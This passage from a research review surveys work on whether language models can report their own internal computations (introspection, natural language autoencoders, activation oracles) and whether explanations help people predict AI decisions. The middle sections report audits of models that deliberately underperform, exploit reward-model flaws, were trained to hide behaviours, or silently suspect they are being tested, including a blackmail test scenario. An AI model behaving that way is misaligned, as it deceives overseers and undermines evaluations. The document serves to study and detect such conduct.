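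Researchers could test more directly whether a model has access to its own internal states by changing one detail in a realistic case, such as a sentence in a loan file, and confirming that this changes the model's decision. They would then ask the model what caused its decision. They would also ask a very similar model to explain the first model's decision, showing it the same file and that decision, in cases where it had decided differently itself. If the first model identified the cause more often across many such cases, general knowledge about loans could not easily explain the difference.

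## Can a model's internal computation be put into words accurately?

Several of the models in those experiments could report on themselves only after further training. Researchers have since tried to develop the ability deliberately, either by training a model to explain itself or by training a second model to read the first one's activations. Both approaches need something to check the explanations against, because otherwise the training could reward explanations that are plausible but inaccurate.

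### Stating hidden weights

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett and colleagues, 2025) reports the GPT-4o study that Lindsey describes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options by a hidden rule, then asked the models to state it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeats the experiment with open models and describes each step.

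The model chooses on behalf of an invented character, for example between two hotels. The character has a hidden weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and the better option is the one with the higher value:

value = sum of [weight × (attribute − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)]

Suppose there are only two attributes. Guest ratings run from 1 to 5 stars and have a weight of 100, while noise runs from 30 to 70 decibels and has a weight of −50:

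| | Rating | Noise | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 4 stars | 60 decibels | 100 × 0.75 − 50 × 0.75 = 37.5 |
| Hotel B | 3 stars | 50 decibels | 100 × 0.5 − 50 × 0.5 = 25 |

The training data contain the two hotels and the answer "A", but not the weights. This one answer shows only that the rating matters more to the character than the noise. The model can learn how much more the rating matters from many such choices.

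After training, the researchers show the model new pairs of hotels and work out the weights it actually uses with *logistic regression*, a statistical method that finds the weights that best predict its choices. Suppose these are 100 and −45. In a separate conversation, they ask the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. A reply of 90 and −50 would be nearly right, but 50 and −100 would be badly wrong, since a character with those weights would choose Hotel B.

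The researchers measure the match with a correlation, which is one reason to use more than two attributes. With only two, any reply that put them in the right order, including 50 and −100, would get a perfect correlation of 1.

The models cannot guess the weights using common sense, because the weights are random, and they cannot infer them from their earlier choices, which are not in the conversation. Plunkett and colleagues found that the models could still report the weights accurately, and that training on correct reports made them better at it. The training also helped with choices whose weights the models had not been taught, where the correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

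The improvement on untaught choices is weaker evidence of access to the decision process. A model's ordinary preferences about hotels are probably much like most people's, so it could describe them fairly well from general knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues suggest this explains why most of their models reported their preferences better than chance before any training.

A model can also follow a rule long before it can state it. Atkinson and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them learned to choose well. Only the largest began to correctly report the new weights behind its choices. In a longer study of that model, its choices early in training correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had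 never trained it to report anything.

### Learning to explain features and causes

Weights on attributes describe a model's behaviour, but in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what happens inside them. They did this to test the *privileged access hypothesis*, that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model trained to explain the same computations.

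They call the model under study the *target* and the model that writes the explanations the *explainer*. Existing interpretability tools supplied the correct answers for three kinds of explanation:

- *Feature descriptions* state what kind of input makes a feature active. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
- *Activation patching* explanations predict what happens if someone copies an activation from another run. For example, if the target is completing "Paris is the capital of" and receives an activation from "Rome is the capital of", will it still answer "France"?
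- *Input ablation* explanations predict what happens if someone removes part of the input. Here, the part was a planted hint such as "Hint: B" after a multiple-choice question.

With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B explained it better than a trained Llama 3.1 8B did. The figures are the share of explanations that were exactly right:

| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
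|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The advantage may come from similarity between the explainer and the target. In the feature-description results, when Llama 3.1 8B was the target, its own trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.1. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the target, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues conclude that an explainer does better the more closely its activations resemble the target's.

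This fits Song and colleagues' finding that similarity between models can look like self-knowledge. In the first two tasks, every explainer also received the activation, so none of them lacked the information. The target's copy was just better at interpreting it. That advantage could be very useful, but it is not privileged access in the sense of having information that an outside observer lacks.

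In the ablation task, the explainers saw only the text, so the 25-point advantage is closer to that sense. This task is also the most relevant to the planted-hint tests, because a model that could reliably predict a hint's effect could disclose it. However, its main comparison did not include a close relative of Qwen3-8B, which might have done just as well.

An explainer trained on the output of other tools can learn their mistakes. The feature labels were noisy enough that the trained explainer's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels did. The explainer is also a modified copy of the target, which is left unchanged, so strictly speaking the explanation comes from a different model than the one that made the decision. Li and colleagues say people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

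The training need not be extensive. The Llama explainer reached 71% to 89% of its final scores with less than 1% of the feature examples. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* describes an add-on of a few thousand numbers that lets a model describe its own activations more reliably. Without it, the model's descriptions were sometimes plausible but entirely made up.

### Reporting hidden habits

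Before a model makes any particular decision, an auditor may want to know what habits it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to correct spelling. They trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes each version describe its habit when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new version whose habits are unknown.

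The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. A team that included some of the same researchers had trained these models not to confess. An auditing agent identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of its investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The agent could make ten guesses per model and needed only one to be correct.

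The adapter also reports habits that a model does not have, usually ones from the adapter's own training. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models that did underperform on purpose, and in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that didn't. An auditor could use this difference to decide which models to examine first, but a single report would be poor evidence about a particular model.

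Another test used a model that had learned to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It had been trained on descriptions of 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked about its own behavior, it acknowledged 16 of these with the adapter and 2 without it. Its answers never mentioned that it was trying to get high scores, so an auditor would have learned about these habits but not the reason for them.

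Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. They do not claim this is introspection in the strict sense.

### Does the report use the same structure as the decision?

Even an accurate report may not come from the process it describes. A model might store a character's weights in one part of the network for making choices and a separate copy elsewhere for describing them. The report would be correct until one copy changed without the other.

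In October 2026, Atkinson and colleagues proposed a way to detect this. They expected a grounded report to depend on the same parts of the network as the decision, and tested the idea in four steps:

1. They started from the two stages of the large Qwen3 model, the early one that chose well but reported badly and the later one that did both well. On top of each, they trained a small adapter to choose for one new character. They repeated this for many characters and kept 32 pairs of adapters in which both chose well but only one reported accurately.
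2. For each adapter, they used *attribution patching*, a method that estimates how much each part contributes to an output. They applied it once while the model was choosing and once while it was reporting. This gave two lists of scores, *a* and *b*.
3. They compared the lists with *cosine similarity*, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖), which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists have nothing in common.
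4. They checked the estimates by switching parts off. They kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how well the adapter still did the other.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Both groups relied most on layer 38 of the network for reporting. The accurate group also relied most on layer 38 for choosing, but the inaccurate group relied most on layer 49, which comes too late in the network to affect layer 38. Consistent with these results, the final check found that the accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the other task.

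A further experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its weights accurately when researchers trained all 40 layers. It did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, perhaps because the weights were stored where the reporting process could access them.

An auditor could use this test without reading the report or even knowing its language. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so the test cannot yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from the later stage of training, which may differ from the early stage in other ways. Shared structure also cannot guarantee that a report is true, because a model could read the right part of itself and misdescribe it. Atkinson and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct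 confabulator".

### Turning activations into text and back

All these methods need examples with known answers, so they are limited to questions that researchers already know how to answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the activation itself as the known answer. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

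If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, because it gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better copy. Together, they form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA).

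This objective doesn't require the description to be readable, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the copies improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries Claude Opus 4.5 had written of what a language model might be attending to at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far during later training.

They score the result by the *fraction of variance explained*:

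1 − (average squared error of the copies) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.50 and the copies had an error of 0.15, the score would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and later reached 0.6 to 0.8. A substantial part of each activation is therefore missing from the text, and the score doesn't show whether that part matters to the model's behaviour.

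The descriptions also became more informative by other measures, such as how well a reader could infer a user's occupation from them. To check for hidden codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructor's copies got only slightly worse, so it was mostly using something that survives translation.

### What auditors found with it

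Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version had sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. They found such examples in the data, which was good independent evidence for the hypothesis.

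In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which does not depend on the NLA, showed the same thing.

NLAs may also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested when it does not say so. If the model behaves well only because of that suspicion, the test is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each of the model's responses and counted a response as test-aware if the description of any point referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. Only 2 of 50 real coding sessions counted as test-aware, and both were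 about designing evaluations.

The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they changed how likely it was to suspect a test. Making the questions more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, and adding a pattern of activations associated with being tested raised it. The measure therefore seems to follow the model's suspicion, but a result of 20% does not mean that the model was 20% sure. The measure can also miss awareness completely. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned a test in writing more often than the NLA detected one, apparently because none of the 50 points fell in the relevant sentences.

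In a final test, auditing agents had to find out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. It had the same hidden aim of exploiting reward models as the model Shenoy and colleagues studied. Agents with an NLA could identify this aim without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools had not done reliably. However, the researchers had built this NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the supposed biases. Some of its output may have come from that information rather than from the activation it was describing.

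The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more often right than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring words were more often right than isolated ones. The researchers use both patterns as rules of thumb, but they could check these rules only on statements about the text, not on statements about what the model was thinking. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training, although the copies kept improving.

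NLAs also use about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so using them on every word of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

### Asking questions of an activation

An *activation oracle* answers a specific question about an activation instead of describing it freely. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a model on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions were about instructions given to the target model, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were about whether a statement was true, or which words came before or after the ones that produced the activation.

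A reader of this kind may seem to be interpreting an activation when it is only recovering the input text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that on some common tests, the activations added nothing to what the reader could work out from the target model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their measures of informativeness. A fair test therefore needs questions whose answers are in the model but not in the text.

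Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They also trained models on facts about invented people and gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. It answered questions such as "What is this person's favourite food?" correctly about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These rates are low, but the oracle could not have got the answers from the prompt.

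NLAs can pass a similar test. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a model with a secret word, then had an NLA describe the difference. This recovered the word for most of the models they tested.

An oracle is more convenient if the auditor already knows what to ask, but the question can suggest an answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds likely, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without being asked. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple changes in wording moved the scores by up to 10%. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express doubt.

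### What an accurate copy proves

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain information about that activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only this. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

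Suppose an NLA describes the activations of a lender's model but writes "income" wherever it should write "debt", and the reverse. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, the reconstruction error will be the same as with correct descriptions, even though these descriptions are false. Translating them into French would not expose the problem either, because the translation would preserve the swap.

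Such a complete swap is unlikely, since both models start out with the ordinary meanings of words. A more realistic worry is that a false statement can still help the reconstructor. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting statements one at a time. On average, deleting true statements damaged the copy most, but deleting false statements related to the text damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true.

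Chalnev independently developed a similar method and found a related gap. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. The descriptions could usually identify an activation, then, while conveying some of its properties poorly.

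One remedy, used in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), is to score descriptions with an independent reconstructor, which has not learned how the verbaliser uses words, as well as the one trained alongside it. An independent reconstructor that read "income" in its ordinary sense would rebuild the wrong activation, revealing that the verbaliser had used the word to mean something else. The paper also scores each statement separately, because a description that is good overall can contain a false sentence. It does not test whether the model goes on to use what the sentence describes.

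### Changing what the text describes

To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. NLAs make this easier because someone can edit the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues change a few words, rebuild activations from the original and edited texts, and take the difference:

Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text)

They then add Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's real activation and let it continue.

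In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. When the researchers edited the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the habit to a house and the carrots to cheese, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and it might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

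A second experiment rules out that explanation. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, without adding anything about odd numbers. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change to the activation. This is the paper's best evidence that a description can capture something the model acts on. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

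These edits show that adding the described content can change an output. To show that the content caused a particular decision, a researcher would also have to remove it and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a lender's model refuses an applicant, and the NLA's description mentions both her debts and her postcode. The researcher could remove the debts in one run and the postcode in another, keeping the two edits the same size. If only removing the postcode led to approval, the postcode would be the more likely cause.

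Even this result would need checking, because the reconstructor is a language model. Given a description of an applicant with no debts, it may rebuild an activation that also pushes the model towards approval. The edit would then have changed the decision directly, as well as the supposed reason for it. To guard against this, the researcher could also rerun the unaltered model on an edited loan file. If editing the file had the same effects as editing the description, the explanation would be much more credible.

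## Do explanations help people predict what a system will do?

An explanation could pass all of these checks and still be useless to its reader. A loan officer might read an accurate account of why the model refused one applicant and have no better idea of what it will decide about the next. An experimenter can test whether the explanation helped her by asking her to predict the model's decisions.

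*Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a system's outputs. Researchers measure what an explanation adds to it by subtraction:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If loan officers correctly predict 60 of a model's 100 decisions without explanations and 70 with them, the gain is 10 percentage points. The 70 alone would not show how much the explanations helped, because people can predict many decisions using common sense.

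### A fair test of prediction

If people predict the same case that the explanation describes, the explanation may give the answer away. Anyone who reads "refused because of her debts" can predict a refusal. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, can reveal the answer less obviously. It makes many small changes to an input, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, and reports the formula's weights and the output it predicts, which is usually the model's answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that three earlier studies used the same cases for the explanations and the predictions.

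They avoided this with two kinds of test. In the *forward* test, people study 16 examples with the model's answers and predict its answers to new cases, then study the same 16 examples with explanations and predict again. In the *counterfactual* test, people see a case and the model's answer, then predict its answer to an altered version of the case. They do this once without an explanation of the original answer and once with one.

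Knowing the subject is another way to score well without understanding the model. If a model is right 80% of the time, someone can predict 80% of its answers just by giving the right ones. Hase and Bansal therefore chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, and told people so.

### Which methods helped

The experiment used two neural networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a person's record to classify whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Without explanations, they correctly predicted 62.7% of the networks' answers about reviews and 70.7% of those about income.

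Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods. *Anchor* gives a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the model very likely to give the same answer. The *prototype* method shows the most similar case that the model has learned. The *decision boundary* method changes the input step by step until the answer flips, and the *composite* method combines the other four. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The last two columns contain the same responses as the first two, grouped by type of test.

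| Method | Reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income and the prototype method's gain on the counterfactual test were statistically significant. Both estimates are rough, and LIME's true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance. People also made every prediction twice, and no group repeated them without explanations, so practice may have contributed to the gains. Practice probably had little effect, because several methods produced no gain.

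Individual cases suggest how the explanations helped. In a review that said a film "pretty much sucks" but had a funny moment or two, the researchers changed "sucks" to "bothers" and made a few other small edits. LIME had listed "funny" and "moment" as the main positive words, and both were still there. With LIME or the prototype method, five of six responses correctly predicted that the system's answer would stay positive, up from three of six.

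Another film review contained the word "bittersweet", which Anchor identified as sufficient for a positive answer. The altered review used "teary" instead, so Anchor's rule no longer applied. To predict the new answer, the reader needed to know whether "bittersweet" was also necessary. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

### The truth and the whole truth

A designer who wants a shorter explanation can leave parts out or replace them with something simpler and less accurate. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how each choice affects people's *mental models*, their internal pictures of how a system works. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that each part is true of the system, which is close to faithfulness, and *complete* to the extent that it covers the whole system.

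The system was a music recommender that picked artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then picked songs by combining the predictions of 100 decision trees. The less sound explanations replaced the 100 trees with one tree, or with a single test on one feature, such as loudness. The less complete ones showed fewer of the similar listeners and left out the overview of how the recommender worked.

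In one study, seventeen people with no background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs and explained why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers counted correct statements about the recommender, subtracted incorrect ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10. Three of the top four scores came from the group whose explanations were highly sound and highly complete. The researchers were surprised because they had expected so much information to overwhelm people.

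People who received a sound but incomplete explanation, one that was true but partial, had some of the worst mental models, perhaps because the complicated decision trees took up their attention. Those who received a complete but simplified explanation had the second-best average score. Kulesza and colleagues therefore advise designers who must simplify to give up soundness before completeness. That may be harmless for song recommendations, but a lender that followed this advice could give an applicant a false reason for refusing her a loan.

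Each group had only four or five people, so these patterns are suggestive at most. The score measures how well people described the recommender, and nobody had to predict which song it would choose next.

### Explanations that language models write

When a language model explains an answer in words, the explanation often implies how the model would answer other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used such expectations to measure *counterfactual simulatability*, which is whether an explanation of one answer lets people infer the model's answers to related questions.

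In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was factually reasonable, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer a related question.

For each explanation, the researchers had language models write related questions. People then decided which answer, if any, the explanation implied. The score, called *precision*, is

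precision = (inferred answers that match the model's) ÷ (questions for which people could infer an answer)

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that took several steps of reasoning. Explanations written before the answer did about as well as those written after it. The researchers also made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation.

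The study had no comparison without explanations, so it does not show how much of the 80% or so came from them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. They told 28 volunteers that a robot had answered a yes-or-no question, and asked them to predict its answer to a follow-up question and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The robot was GPT-4. The volunteers did this without its explanation and then with it:

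| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth write in their abstract that explanations "consistently" improved accuracy for both people and language models. That overstates the human results, which they describe as modest and uneven in their discussion. Confidence rose much more, and that increase is harder to attribute to chance.

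The volunteers' comments show how an explanation can help or mislead. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap school lunches, and a volunteer could apply that criterion directly to the follow-up question. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, from which a volunteer inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger. The researchers use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

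### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers now have a language model make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training a second model, with the same design as the one being explained, to imitate it with and without explanations. The difference in accuracy serves as a proxy for how much the explanations would help a person.

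Hong and Roth's results are a reason for caution. They gave the prediction task to two language models as well as to people. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. People, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, gained 2 points. The models first decided whether they had enough information to infer an answer, so part of their gain may have come from attempting more questions. On cases both had judged, the model's predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

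Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But the questions were about what an explanation implied, and answering them is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting how a model will behave.

Like the simulated users of the ENEXA chatbot, a language model may predict correctly without needing the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) states in its subtitle that such simulators can bypass explanations. Simulators' results are still useful for comparing explanations with little effort. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model predicted another model's answers better when it saw the most influential sentence of the source text in a fixed template. Rewriting explanations in more fluent prose did not reliably help. Whether people would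 respond the same way is an open question.

### Reading a chain of thought

A chain of thought gives readers much more information than a short explanation, but they have to work out how its steps relate to each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps influenced later ones. They took chains of thought that two open models had written for school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write the next part again. If the meaning of a later sentence changed, that sentence had depended on the deleted one.

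Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. In each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier sentences marked, and had to pick which of the four would change the target if it were missing. A hint showed how the target would change. They could earn bonuses for good scores and spent an average of 52 seconds on each question.

People answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best person scored 48%. On 25 of the questions, at least half the people chose the same answer, but that answer was correct on only 40% of those questions.

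One of the questions shows why the task is so hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 metres. The correct answer is an earlier sentence in which the model writes that it will break the problem down step by step. Without that sentence, the model instead went on to plan what to find first. Another earlier sentence looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but it is the wrong answer.

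Removing the restatement made no difference because the original problem also contains the number. The *Lady Ada* example has the same difficulty. Readers who chose the restatement predicted the test result incorrectly, although they were right that the model needed to get the number from somewhere. The experiment therefore shows that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence, but they may still understand the reasoning and be able to predict the model's final answer.

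People also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that something in Qwen's text led readers to choose the wrong sentences.

### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand a familiar device, such as a zip, until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the usual demonstration, people rate their understanding of a device, write down how it works and rate themselves again. The second rating tends to be lower, because writing the explanation exposes gaps they had not noticed.

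An explanation of an AI system could encourage the same illusion, since it gives the reader a sense of how the system works that she may never have to use. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident but barely more accurate, and Belton and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in their credit experiment. Neither study asked people to explain the system and rate themselves again, so the illusion is only one possible reason for the mismatch. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) draw on a theory of how people make sense of surprising events to propose another: people who have one plausible explanation are not inclined to look for the accurate one.

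The length of an explanation can alone raise people's confidence in an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. In one experiment, some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one and some with only a statement of the model's certainty. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

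Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The score was how often people gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one when the two were paired, so guessing would give 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. Judging an answer is different from predicting it, but this result shows the same gap between confidence and knowledge. That gap could lead people to accept wrong advice.

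A person can find an explanation clear because it is well written, trust it because it sounds competent, or like it because it is short, without knowing what the system will do next. Hase and Bansal asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the system's reasons. The ratings were not noticeably related to whether people then predicted the system's next answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a small relationship is still possible. People gave the composite method some of the highest ratings, although it produced no clear gain in accuracy.

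Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between explanations' precision and people's ratings of their plausibility. Inconsistent ratings can't explain this result, because different people's ratings correlated at 0.39 with one another. The researchers warn that training models to write explanations people approve of may therefore not make the models more predictable.

People can trust an explanation more while understanding the system less. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, the group with the second-best mental models trusted its explanations least. These participants had noticed that their simplified explanations kept citing a single feature, and they were right to doubt them. The group that received true but incomplete explanations trusted them more but understood the system less well.

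Ratings are still useful to designers, because people may ignore an explanation they find confusing or not worth the effort, even if it could have taught them a lot.

### When explanations helped

The clearest gain in these experiments was 11 points, from LIME on income records, compared with 1 point on film reviews. Every income record has the same few attributes, so readers can apply what they learn about education or working hours to the next case, whereas the words in one review may not appear in the next. Hong and Roth's gains also varied with the type of question. The largest was 6 points, when the follow-up question added relevant facts, but there were too few predictions for any type of question to draw a firm conclusion.

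An explanation seems most useful when it states a rule that the model really applies and that clearly covers the new case. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports a finding by Limpijankit and colleagues that explanations help more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge. The need for a shared rule may explain the difference. A model's explanation of how it summarises a text may describe a method it will use again, but its explanation of one factual answer about Morocco may not help a reader predict its other answers.

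The effect of the reader's expertise is less clear. Hase and Bansal accepted only students with some technical training, because the explanations involved probabilities, and screened out two who did not understand the task, so their methods might help the general public even less. But Levy and colleagues found that neither a scientific background nor familiarity with chains of thought improved people's scores. In the research that Kaur and colleagues review, experience with machine learning also gave people expectations that led them to rely on explanations too much or too little.

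Knowledge of the subject may be more useful than knowledge of AI. A specialist might notice a mistake in a fluent explanation, but the participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues mostly lacked specialist knowledge. They got 51% of multiple-choice questions right with GPT-3.5's help, while the model alone got 52% right. Participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers selected cases in which the explanation's wording ("I am not sure", "I am sure") matched the probability the model had given its answer. However, this did not make their own answers more accurate.

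Readers may also need to ask about what the explanation left out. Everyone in Kulesza and colleagues' study believed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman asked whether it used lyrics. The researcher refused to answer, so she reread the list of features and worked out that it probably did not, but a user at home might have kept the false belief.

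Letting people choose how much to read can also help. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* reports that readers who could open further details at their own pace took in much more than those given a summary, with about the same mental effort. Giving readers all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. Readers were most comfortable with the summaries, though the researchers distinguish this from finding them adequate. The study measured how well people criticised an explanation and did not ask them to predict anything.

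None of the prediction experiments above let people question the system, and Chen and colleagues left that to future work. With a language model, the most informative follow-up may be to ask about a new case rather than ask for more reasons. Someone who had read the explanation about bacon in Casablanca could ask about pork belly and see the explanation fail. A new conversation would be a better test, because in the same one the model might adjust its answer to agree with what it had already written.

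## Do explanations help people catch and correct a system's mistakes?

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 applications with a system that predicts whether each applicant will repay. The system is right about 80 of them. The officer accepts 80% of its right predictions and 50% of its wrong ones. When the system starts giving explanations, she finds it more convincing and accepts 90% of the right predictions and 70% of the wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong prediction.

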